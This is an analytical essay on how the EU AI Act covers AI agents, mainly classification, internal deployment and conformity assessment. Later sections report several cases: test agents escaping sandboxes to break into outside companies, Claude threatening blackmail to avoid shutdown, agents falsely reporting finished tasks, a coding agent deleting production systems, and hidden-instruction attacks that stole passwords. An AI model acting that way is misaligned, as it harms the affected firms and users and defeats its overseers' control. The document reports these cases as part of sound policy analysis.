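Paragraph 75 of the draft rules out this option. When several AI systems form a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would assess them as a single system. The paragraph explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The three agents would therefore form one high-risk system, regardless of any exemptions each might have had alone.

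Separable functions can keep their exemption. For example, if a manager reads the applications and picks five people to interview, a separate agent that only books the interviews contributes nothing to the choice.

Paragraph 90 removes the exceptions for a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", but does not repeat paragraph 75's condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would make an interview-scheduling agent high-risk as soon as it worked with any other agent, even one that orders stationery. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of interview scheduling as exempt, so it is more sensible to read the paragraph 75 condition into paragraph 90. Paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons rather than complex systems, so the Commission evidently needs to revise the text.

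The looser wording affects companies that sell components. BSA complains that the draft treats the developer of a component as the developer of the larger high-risk system. Under paragraph 75 alone, authorities could hold responsible only the company that combined the agents. But under paragraph 90, the component itself loses its exemption. A company that sells a CV-reading agent could then become the provider of a high-risk system because a customer connected that agent to a ranking agent, possibly without telling the company.

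### How well real agents fit the categories

Nannini and colleagues sorted agents into nine categories and listed the laws each one triggers. The table shows only the part that concerns the high-risk class.

| Agent category | Typical actions | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | If part of credit or insurance decisions |
| HR and recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | Yes, under Annex III, point 4(a) |
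| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | No trigger listed |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | If it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Qualifies leads, drafts messages | No trigger listed |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | If it feeds into high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Diagnoses and repairs faults | If it runs critical infrastructure |
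| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Yes, as a medical device under Annex I |
| Personal assistant | Manages mail, meetings and travel | No trigger listed |

Most of these agents have the same basic design, so their risk class depends on what they do and whom it affects. Two of the "yes" entries are too broad. A healthcare agent that only manages appointments is probably not a medical device, and Article 6(1) covers only devices that require third-party assessment. An HR agent that only schedules interviews would be exempt under the Commission's draft, unless it used applicants' attributes to decide who got an interview.

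The table works best for specialised products. The office agent fits the finance row when it pays invoices and the personal assistant row when it books meetings. When it carries out the manager's request, it also fits the recruitment row.

Companies had trouble applying the categories before agents were common. In March 2023, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI published appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which classified 106 AI systems used in business functions (the count is from the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, 2024). It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly place the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

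These results are out of date because the study used the competing drafts that preceded the Act's adoption and did not consider the exceptions in Article 6(3). Some cases were unclear only because the researchers had too little information about the system. Since then, the Commission's draft has provided twenty practical examples for recruitment alone, of which nine are high-risk, six fall outside the listed use and five are exempt. A company with a CV-ranking tool or an interview scheduler can now classify it with little doubt.

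*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute, examined 628 German AI start-ups under the adopted Act. It could not conclusively classify 69 of them (11%) and found about a quarter of the rest to be high-risk. The unclassified share was 40% in the earlier study, but the difference does not measure how much clearer the law has become, because the studies used different samples and methods. The later study also considered only each start-up's highest-risk use, which raises the high-risk share. Both studies classified defined uses, which a general agent does not have.

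### Agents presented as usable for anything

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission would judge an agent's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes or agrees with customers, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

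A disclaimer in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses can work, but only if the limits are clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. It does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses.

The office agent could be sold in four ways, each with the same model, scaffold and tools:

| How the provider presents the agent | Before the manager's request | After the request |
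|---|---|---|
| "Assistant for the accounts department", with nothing about hiring | Not high-risk | Not high-risk as sold |
| "Assistant for any office task", with no exclusions | High-risk | High-risk |
| "Assistant for any office task", with hiring excluded in the terms but a CV-ranking demonstration on the website | High-risk | High-risk |
| "Assistant for any office task", with hiring and the other Annex III uses concretely excluded everywhere | Not high-risk | Not high-risk as sold |

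In every row, the class of the product as sold depends on the provider's documents. The request does not affect it, because the provider must classify the product before placing it on the market. In the second and third rows, the agent is high-risk even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. In the first and last rows, the manager has gone beyond the intended purpose, and the firm may take on a provider's duties if this amounts to changing that purpose.

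Tool access can help show what an agent is intended for, but it does not determine the class alone, since all four versions have the same tools. The mailbox and calendar make it feasible for the agent to rank applicants and invite them, which strengthens the case against a provider with vague documents. An agent that could open only PDFs in the invoices folder would be less likely to be used for recruitment. A product advertised for ranking applicants would be high-risk even if it could only read a folder of CVs.

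The first row depends on a reading that the Commission has not stated explicitly for agents. Under paragraph 77 of the draft, a system whose intended purpose includes no Annex III use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2), and "accounts department" is a narrow purpose. ACT has asked the Commission to confirm that the broad abilities of a general-purpose model do not make a narrow product built on it high-risk.

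### Closing a gap or catching nearly everything

Without paragraph 12, a company could sell an agent for all office work, never mention hiring, and have no high-risk duties when customers used it to hire people, while a competitor that honestly advertised a recruitment tool would have all of them. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional material, and an offer to do any office task covers hiring, so the Commission's reading has a reasonable basis in the text.

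BSA replies that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It would treat a general-purpose system as not high-risk if the provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses, and would hold customers responsible if they choose such a use. It argues that providers may be unable to control or see what customers do. BSA has some support in the Act, whose rule on customers who change a system's purpose expressly mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk. Lawmakers must therefore have expected some to exist.

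The condition about feasible and foreseeable uses will keep few agents out of the high-risk category. An agent that can read documents and write email can grade exams, assess benefit claims or check whether a borrower is creditworthy, and its provider can foresee all of these uses. Almost every general-purpose agent would therefore be high-risk if its provider did nothing to prevent it.

Providers can keep their agents out of the high-risk class by excluding the Annex III uses in all their materials. This costs little compared with meeting the high-risk rules in up to eight areas at once, so most providers will probably do it. The agents that remain in the class will mainly be those whose providers want to sell them for hiring, lending or other listed uses, and these providers should be doing the compliance work.

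Paragraph 12 is weak because excluding a use in writing does not prevent it. In the last row of the table, the provider has done everything the Commission asks, and the agent still ranks the forty applicants when the manager tells it to. The applicants get none of the protection that the high-risk rules would have required from the provider, and responsibility may pass to a small firm that has probably never read the instructions. This result is close to what BSA wants but requires more paperwork, although customers would at least get a clear warning and providers would have to take down their CV-ranking demonstrations.

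The final guidelines could improve on this by including examples of sufficient exclusions, which BSA and ACT both request and the draft's general principles lack. They could also specify when a provider should back up its exclusions with technical limits. Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers of general agent platforms either restrict the intended purpose both contractually and technically or design for the most demanding use they can foresee. For the office agent, a technical limit might be a check in the scaffold that detects and blocks requests to rank job applicants. A determined manager could get around the check by asking for summaries with the strongest applicants first, but it would stop the plain request that most managers would make.

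## Where capability and deployment categories disagree

Under the AI Act, an agent has two classifications. Its model may or may not have systemic risk, and its intended use may or may not be high-risk. Neither classification affects the other, so there are four combinations:

| | High-risk use | No high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| **Model with systemic risk** | Clinical agent that suggests diagnoses | Coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software |
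| **Model without systemic risk** | CV-screening agent on a small open model | Network-operations agent on a small model, with broad permissions |

The office agent is in the same cell as the coding agent when it pays invoices, because its example model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If its provider advertises it for ranking job applicants, it moves to the clinical agent's cell.

### Four agents and the duties that apply

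Suppose a different company built each agent, using another company's model, and the high-risk rules already apply. Both small models have 8 billion parameters. The CV screener's model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so it counts as a general-purpose model under the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23. The network agent's model was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, which took 9.6 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold.

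| Agent | Duties of the model provider | Duties of the agent's provider | Duties of the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | High-risk duties, plus the medical device rules | Monitor the agent and assign people to oversee it |
| Coding | Same as for the clinical agent | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
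| CV-screening | Copyright policy and a summary of the training data | High-risk duties | Monitor the agent and assign people to oversee it |
| Network-operations | None | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |

The provider of the CV screener's model has few duties, partly because the model is open. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the limited exemptions that remove most of the documentation duties for open models.

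Some rules apply to all four agents. Article 5 prohibits practices such as subliminal manipulation. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) reads "directly" narrowly, so that a chatbot has to disclose what it is but an agent that emails a restaurant does not. On that reading, the office agent could write to suppliers without revealing that it is software.

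**The clinical agent** is subject to the most duties, but the makers of its tools have almost none. Suppose it looks up maximum doses in a database that another company maintains. That company is neither a model provider nor a system provider, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act relies mainly on contracts to obtain information from such suppliers. If the database is out of date, the agent's builder or the hospital has to notice.

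A hospital could use a general-purpose agent for diagnosis. Under earlier EU law on medical devices, courts have held that the manufacturer's stated purpose determines whether software is a medical device. By that test, the agent would not be a medical device, and on a strict reading it would not be high-risk under the AI Act's product route. Hacker and Holweg argue that the Act's rule on changes of purpose should take priority, making the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. They want guidelines or an amendment to confirm this.

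A coding agent can cause a lot of damage even if the company that built it has no high-risk duties. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) cites an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops and tablets worldwide, and find that it falls under neither Annex I nor Annex III. The model provider has to assess risks such as cyber offence and loss of control, but the agent's builder decides whether the agent can change live systems, and no high-risk duty applies to that decision.

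**The CV-screening agent** is the reverse case. The model's provider does not have to test it for dangerous capabilities, which seems reasonable for a small model that reads job applications. Applicants' main protection comes from the duties of the agent's provider and the employer. But private employers do not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, as Gardhouse and Oueslati note. There may also be a gap when applicants hide instructions to the agent in their CVs. The Act lists attacks for system providers to guard against, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, but does not name hidden instructions. A court could still count them as adversarial examples, because both are inputs designed to produce a wrong result.

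**The network-operations agent** has the fewest duties. Suppose it runs the network of a chain of furniture shops and can restart servers, change firewall rules and close staff accounts. One wrong change could stop every till in the chain. Annex III's critical infrastructure category does not include a furniture chain's network, and the model is too small for any model duties. Neither scheme therefore requires anyone to test the agent, limit its permissions or keep a person in charge of it.

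### The argument against regulating artefacts

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's basic design produces such gaps. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The Act attaches its duties to artefacts, by which they mean discrete models and systems.
2. It classifies these artefacts largely in advance, systems by intended use and models by capability, for which training compute serves as an approximation.
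3. An agent's actions, and so its risks, depend on the environment in which it works, the tools it can use and the permissions it has.
4. Someone can change all of these after classification without changing the agent's intended use or its model's training compute.
5. Therefore an agent can become riskier without anyone acquiring heavier duties.

The first two premises are broadly accurate but need qualifying. Providers of models with systemic risk must consider tools and scaffolds when they evaluate a model, and must keep monitoring it after release. The Act's definition of intended purpose also includes the "specific context and conditions of use". If a provider sells the network agent as a tool that only reads logs, and later as one that carries out repairs, the intended purpose has arguably changed. But this change can affect the agent's class only if the new purpose is high-risk.

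To support the third premise, Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A second round, with better models and another agent acting as "CEO", went substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is one anecdote about small sums, but the large difference came from a change of location and customers, which would not have altered the system's classification under a compute threshold or a list of uses.

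The fourth premise is easy to confirm with the network agent. At first it may only suggest repairs for an engineer to carry out. After a few good months, a manager lets it make the changes itself, in all the shops at once. The agent's class stays the same, although a mistake that would have taken the engineer a minute to fix can now close the whole chain for a day.

The conclusion that risk can rise without heavier duties therefore holds, although the argument doesn't establish how often this happens. It matters much less for the clinical agent and the CV screener, because their providers must already manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from new tools or permissions. The argument is strongest for agents with no high-risk use, whose providers have no such duty.

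Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour, and to make more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation. They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already provide under the Act, because no single company can see how agents from several companies interact.

### The technology-neutral defence

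The usual reply is that a law on AI should depend on what a product does to people, not on how engineers built it. The Commission's service desk takes this approach when it treats the existing definitions as sufficient for agents. Most of the reasoning comes from Hacker and Holweg, although they also want some changes. They argue that the risks of agents do not generally differ in substance from those of other AI systems and depend on the context of use. For example, an applicant wrongly rejected by an agent suffers the same loss as one wrongly rejected by an older ranking program.

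Rules that don't single out agents also last longer. The Act's definition of an AI system covered agents before they were widely used. A special category for agents would have needed its own definition, and experts still disagree about what counts as an agent and how autonomous it has to be. If a new use turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can propose adding it to Annex III without deciding whether the products involved are agents.

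The remaining gaps would then be a matter for other laws. Nannini and colleagues list seven EU laws that can apply to the provider of an agent alongside the AI Act, besides the rules for particular sectors. Hacker and Holweg consider three kinds of law particularly relevant:

- The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for manufacturers of products with digital elements, a category that can include agents. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.
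- The NIS 2 Directive strengthens security management and incident reporting in organisations that count as essential or important.
- General tort law and the revised Product Liability Directive give injured parties a way to claim compensation.

This defence is convincing for the clinical agent and the CV screener, where the use accounts for most of the risk. It is weaker for the network agent, because a well-secured agent can still make a harmful change that its owner has authorised, and liability law applies only after the damage. Adding "network operations" to Annex III would not be a good solution, since it would cover both an agent that only reads logs and one that can shut down the network. These agents differ in their permissions, which intended use describes poorly.

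### Moving oversight to the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight towards the orchestration layer, which splits a larger job into parts, assigns each part to an agent, passes information between the agents, checks the results and decides when to wait for human approval. A language model often does this coordinating. If the furniture chain used one agent to detect faults, another to plan repairs and a third to carry them out, the orchestrator would decide which repairs went ahead.

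The orchestrator is a sensible place for controls, because a single rule there can cover every agent below it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that whoever operates the orchestration layer maintain coherent oversight across the chain when agents delegate work or cross organisational boundaries. It also recommends matching human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing approval requirements only when an agent has proved reliable. The network agent, for example, might be allowed to restart a single server without approval but have to ask before changing every firewall.

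The recommendation assumes that one party operates the layer. On a platform such as HubSpot's, the provider and the customer share control, so a legal duty would have to specify what each is responsible for.

Hacker and Holweg's concrete proposals are narrower than their general argument. They want a mandatory oversight protocol for autonomous agents, with minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope and written records of the results. One reason is that agents can work too fast, and on too many tasks at once, for a person to follow in real time. But the protocol would apply only in high-risk uses, so it would improve supervision of the clinical agent and the CV screener, and not of the coding agent or the network agent.

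They do consider a remedy that would cover those two, a new category of "GPAI agents" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). It would apply to widely used base agents that other companies build into their own products. The builder would have duties similar to those of a model provider, adapted to matters such as tool safety and limits on autonomy. There are good arguments for such a category:

- Fixing a problem once in the base agent is cheaper than fixing it in every product that contains it.
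- The scaffold can create risks that the rules for models do not cover.
- An agent on a small model can be as risky as one on a model with systemic risk.
- Some important uses, such as installing software updates, are not on any list.

Hacker and Holweg counter that most of the risk comes from the model, that another layer of rules would be expensive for small companies, and that other laws already cover part of the problem. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, but that the case for it may strengthen as agents become more independent of their models.

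Their first counterargument does not apply to the network agent, whose model has no regulatory duties attached to it and would do little harm without its permissions. Their point about cost is stronger, because a category that covered every company with a scaffold would include thousands of small firms, most with harmless products. Such a category would therefore need a further test of what an agent can change. The furniture chain's agent might also fall outside the new category, because nobody else builds products on it.

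### Unreleased models that reach real systems

The four agents above are in ordinary use, but in 2026 three leading AI companies reported that agents still in testing had gained access to other organisations' systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

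Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test, as Soares reports. Anthropic also disclosed similar incidents, in which one of its recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

These incidents raise the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that nobody can buy. The Commission says it does. When journalists asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down frontier development, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

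Some lawyers are less sure. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model leaves testing. Gori sees the Act as a product law that relies on terms such as "placing on the market", which an unreleased model may not meet. The text supports these doubts, since Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term describes a trial that a provider plans outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an escape from a closed test.

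The Commission's position works well for a model that later goes on sale, because its provider then has duties that apply retroactively to all of its development, including the tests. But if the duties depend on market placement, they may never begin for a model that the developer never releases. At the time of an incident, even the developer may not know whether it will release the model.

The Hugging Face incident is a relatively easy case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, but Soares reports that it had not filed a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service.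 The Commission evidently believes the Act covers at least some testing incidents.

It has also begun to act on that belief. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office sent formal requests for information after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. It is less certain that the office can go further, because its strongest powers, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, have little effect on a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that even a provider with a released model can say it has shut that model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests clarifying which safeguards regulators can require, such as cutting off internet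 access until the provider has solved the problem.

American state laws largely avoid the issue of market placement, because a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. Their weakness is the definition of a reportable incident. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories, and Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

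- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Public reports do not show whether OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and, as far as anyone outside knows, did not aim to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
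- The behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under these laws. They object that a regulator often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive without the information that a report would contain. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is harmed, as well as regular information about unreleased models.

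The EU can require a report on an incident like this one, but it is unclear whether the Act covers every model involved. The state laws can cover a model before its release, but they require a report only in extreme cases. The EU's problem would be simpler to fix, because lawmakers could state that the duties for models with systemic risk begin with the training run, even if the developer never releases the model.

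### Agents that stay inside the company that built them

A company can also use an agent regularly without ever selling it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Arnold and Llerena expect developers will often use stronger models internally than the public can buy, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

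The Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo's main argument for including it is that "putting into service" covers the supply of a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". An AI company that builds an agent to rank applicants for jobs at its Dublin office would therefore have a high-risk system, even if no other company used it. The high-risk rules would also apply to the furniture chain if it built its own agent and used it for hiring.

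The argument is less direct for the model inside the agent, because the Act provides for putting a system into service but, for a general-purpose model, only for placing it on the market. Recital 97 largely closes this gap by extending the model duties to providers that build their own model into their own system, and its exception for internal work does not cover models with systemic risk. However, a recital is not binding, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

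Location could also matter, because a company that uses an agent only at its headquarters in California is not putting it to "own use in the Union". The Act might still apply if people in the EU use the agent's output, another route Pistillo examines. If the agent writes code for a product sold in Europe, the company could argue that Europeans use the product, not the agent's output.

Pistillo reconciles the Act's provisions by distinguishing between an internal agent before and after the company puts it to use. On this reading, Article 2(8) excludes the earlier research and testing from the Act. The Act applies once staff use the agent for real work, unless Article 2(6) exempts it because the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research and development. This reading is plausible, but Pistillo calls the question open. California's SB 53 is more explicit and requires large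 frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

The research exemption matters most for agents that help build the next generation of AI models. An agent that also repairs the company's billing software falls outside the exemption because research is not its sole purpose. A company that reserves its strongest agent for AI research has a stronger claim to the exemption, although a court might not regard commercial model development as scientific research. Yet the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so the exemption could exclude from the Act the internal agents that regulators have most reason to examine.

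## What conformity assessment checks in an agent

An agent that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. From December 2027, a company that sells one will first have to establish that it meets the Act's requirements, through a check called a conformity assessment. The check comes from EU product law, which uses it for toys, radio equipment and pressure vessels. It works best for products that behave the same way after the sale as they did in the test.

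### From technical file to registration

Suppose a software company with twenty employees builds the office agent on another company's model and advertises it for recruitment. It has to go through these steps:

1. The company sets up a quality management system under Article 17, which means written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its products.
2. It identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and tests the agent. One obvious risk is that the agent ranks women below equally qualified men.
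3. It compiles a technical file on the agent's purpose, design, data, test results and arrangements for human oversight. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
4. It carries out the assessment. The procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* has three parts. The company checks its quality system against Article 17, checks the technical file against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file.
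5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for the result.
6. It adds the CE marking, the same two letters that appear on toys. For software, the marking can be digital.
7. It registers the agent in an EU database and can start selling it.

No authority approves the agent at any of these steps. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the provider decides which risk class its system belongs to, which obligations apply and whether the system meets them. A national authority can later ask for the file and order corrections.

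### Which agents need an outside assessor

Some high-risk systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. The assessment route can also depend on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply. The table combines the rules on the Commission's *Article 43* page with the Omnibus changes.

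| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8 | Agent that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Biometrics (Annex III, area 1), harmonised standards fully applied | Call-centre agent that infers callers' emotions from their voices | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | The same call-centre agent | A notified body |
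| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I | Clinical agent that counts as a medical device | Depends on the product law, usually a notified body |

Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including hiring, lending, education and justice. Of the nine categories of agent that Nannini and colleagues list, only healthcare agents normally need assessment by a notified body. If a system falls under both Annex III and a product law in Section A, the product law's procedure applies. The Omnibus moved machinery out of Section A, so an agent that controls factory machines no longer goes through the AI Act's assessment.

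A notified body examines the quality system and the technical file, then keeps the quality system under surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the body must carry out its own. When one company has developed both the model and the system, the AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment but delegates the work to notified bodies. This rule affects few agents because it excludes the products in Annex I, which leaves mainly biometric systems.

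The number of notified bodies ready to assess agents is uncertain but probably small. The recitals of the Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) list delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks among the problems behind the amendment. Organisations that already assess medical devices and other Section A products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The rules for those products start on 2 August 2028, which leaves last-minute applicants about six months to obtain designation and assess their first systems. Designations also depend on the technology. The Omnibus has separate codes for systems built on general-purpose models, so an organisation that can assess a conventional diagnostic program may not be able to assess a clinical agent.

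### Accuracy when there is no right answer

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must state that level in the instructions. Accuracy is easy to measure for some of the recruitment agent's work. The company can give the agent a thousand CVs, ask which ones list a bookkeeping qualification, and count the mistakes.

The ranking has no such answer key. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. The company could compare the agent's top five applicants with a recruiter's, but two recruiters might agree on only three of the five. An agent that matches one of them on three names would then have an accuracy of 60%, even though it is as close to that recruiter as a human colleague would be.

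Past hiring decisions are a worse benchmark. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities, a pattern it had learned from earlier hiring. Such a tool could score well when tested against those decisions because it reproduces their bias.

Article 15 also requires consistent performance. Assessors usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy over time, so this measure has the same weakness. The company could instead test whether the agent picks the same five people when it receives the forty applications in a different order. This test doesn't require knowing which five are the right choice, and a manager would understand the result immediately. But an agent that always picks the same wrong people would pass.

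### Robustness outside the test

A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people and other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of Article 15's performance requirements for agents, because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. But they object that the Act concentrates on technical faults and on remedies such as backup systems and fail-safe plans.

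Agents can cause harm when no component has failed. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude worked in a simulated company and read in the company's email that managers planned to shut Claude down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A backup system would not have helped, because the software was running normally. In a simpler and older example from real markets, researchers found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations had learned to keep margins high at customers' expense. This result depended on how several companies' systems reacted to one another.

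The recruitment agent's environment will also change. The company may test it on bookkeepers' CVs in English, while customers use it for nurses' CVs in Polish. Applicants may learn which phrases it favours, and within a year most of the CVs it reads could use them. The technical file would then no longer describe the conditions in which the agent works.

Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring risk management throughout the system's life, but only for risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harms that emerge unexpectedly in use. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because an agent's design includes its tools, approval points and spending limits, and a provider can use these to restrict the agent's actions even when it cannot predict them.

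### Following and stopping an agent

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

Each of these is harder with an agent. Suppose the recruitment agent sends thirty-five rejections, one per second. If the manager takes twenty seconds to notice that the first is wrong, the stop button prevents only the last fifteen. It cannot recall the other twenty, and there may be no safe state to return to once an applicant has read a rejection and accepted another job. Automatic shutdown has a different weakness, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, because somebody has to specify in advance which events trigger it.

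Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is therefore not enough when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. Here Nannini and colleagues call for intervention while the agent is working, such as a confirmation before it sends the rejection letters. They want the scaffold to pause only the steps that depend on the pending decision, so the agent could continue to reserve interview rooms while the manager reads the letters. People are more likely to switch off an approval point that blocks all their work.

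Telling the model to respect human oversight is not a reliable safeguard either. Nannini and colleagues say a model might evade oversight despite clear instructions because its training text contains many examples of people and organisations doing so, and because reinforcement learning may have rewarded it. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed that they had not. A manager who relies on an agent's own progress reports may therefore be overseeing very little, although the study does not measure how often false reports occur in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail.

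Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but in their reading the deployer does not have to implement the specified measures. This seems too strong, because deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people. However, it is doubtful that the general duty to follow instructions would oblige a small firm to set up a complicated monitoring system. The person assigned to oversight might then become what one legal scholar calls a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

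### Recording a chain of tool calls

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For a program that scores one CV at a time, a useful log could consist of the CV, the score, the date and the software version. An agent produces its result through a chain of actions, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

Suppose a job applicant with six years of experience asks why the firm rejected her, and the agent had treated her as having none. To find the cause, the firm needs to know what text the agent extracted from her PDF, which instructions and notes from earlier runs it received, what it asked each tool to do, what each tool returned, and whether the manager approved the rejection. A log of these steps might show that the PDF reader dropped the second page. A log of only the agent's final ranking and explanation would not reveal the error.

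Because the agent's explanation may not reflect what determined the ranking, the scaffold and the tools should produce the log. Nannini and colleagues recommend recording each tool call with the permission used, the data accessed and the outcome, and marking whether the user or the AI started the action. Another company may hold some of these records. If the agent retrieves applications from an online job board, for example, the job board may have the only record of whether it delivered all forty.

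A complete log also contains a lot of personal data. In guidance on agents from February 2026, which Nannini and colleagues summarise, Spain's data protection authority wants an agent's memory kept separate for different users and activities and deleted after strict time limits. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. The company can meet both demands by storing the log separately from the agent's memory. A rejection would then stay on record for a complaint, but the agent could not use it when ranking the next group of applicants.

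### Permissions outside the model

Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to change how a system is used or how it performs. An agent that reads strangers' documents is an easy target. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which attackers hid instructions in a website and got Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code. An applicant could similarly hide instructions in a CV by writing them in white text on a white background.

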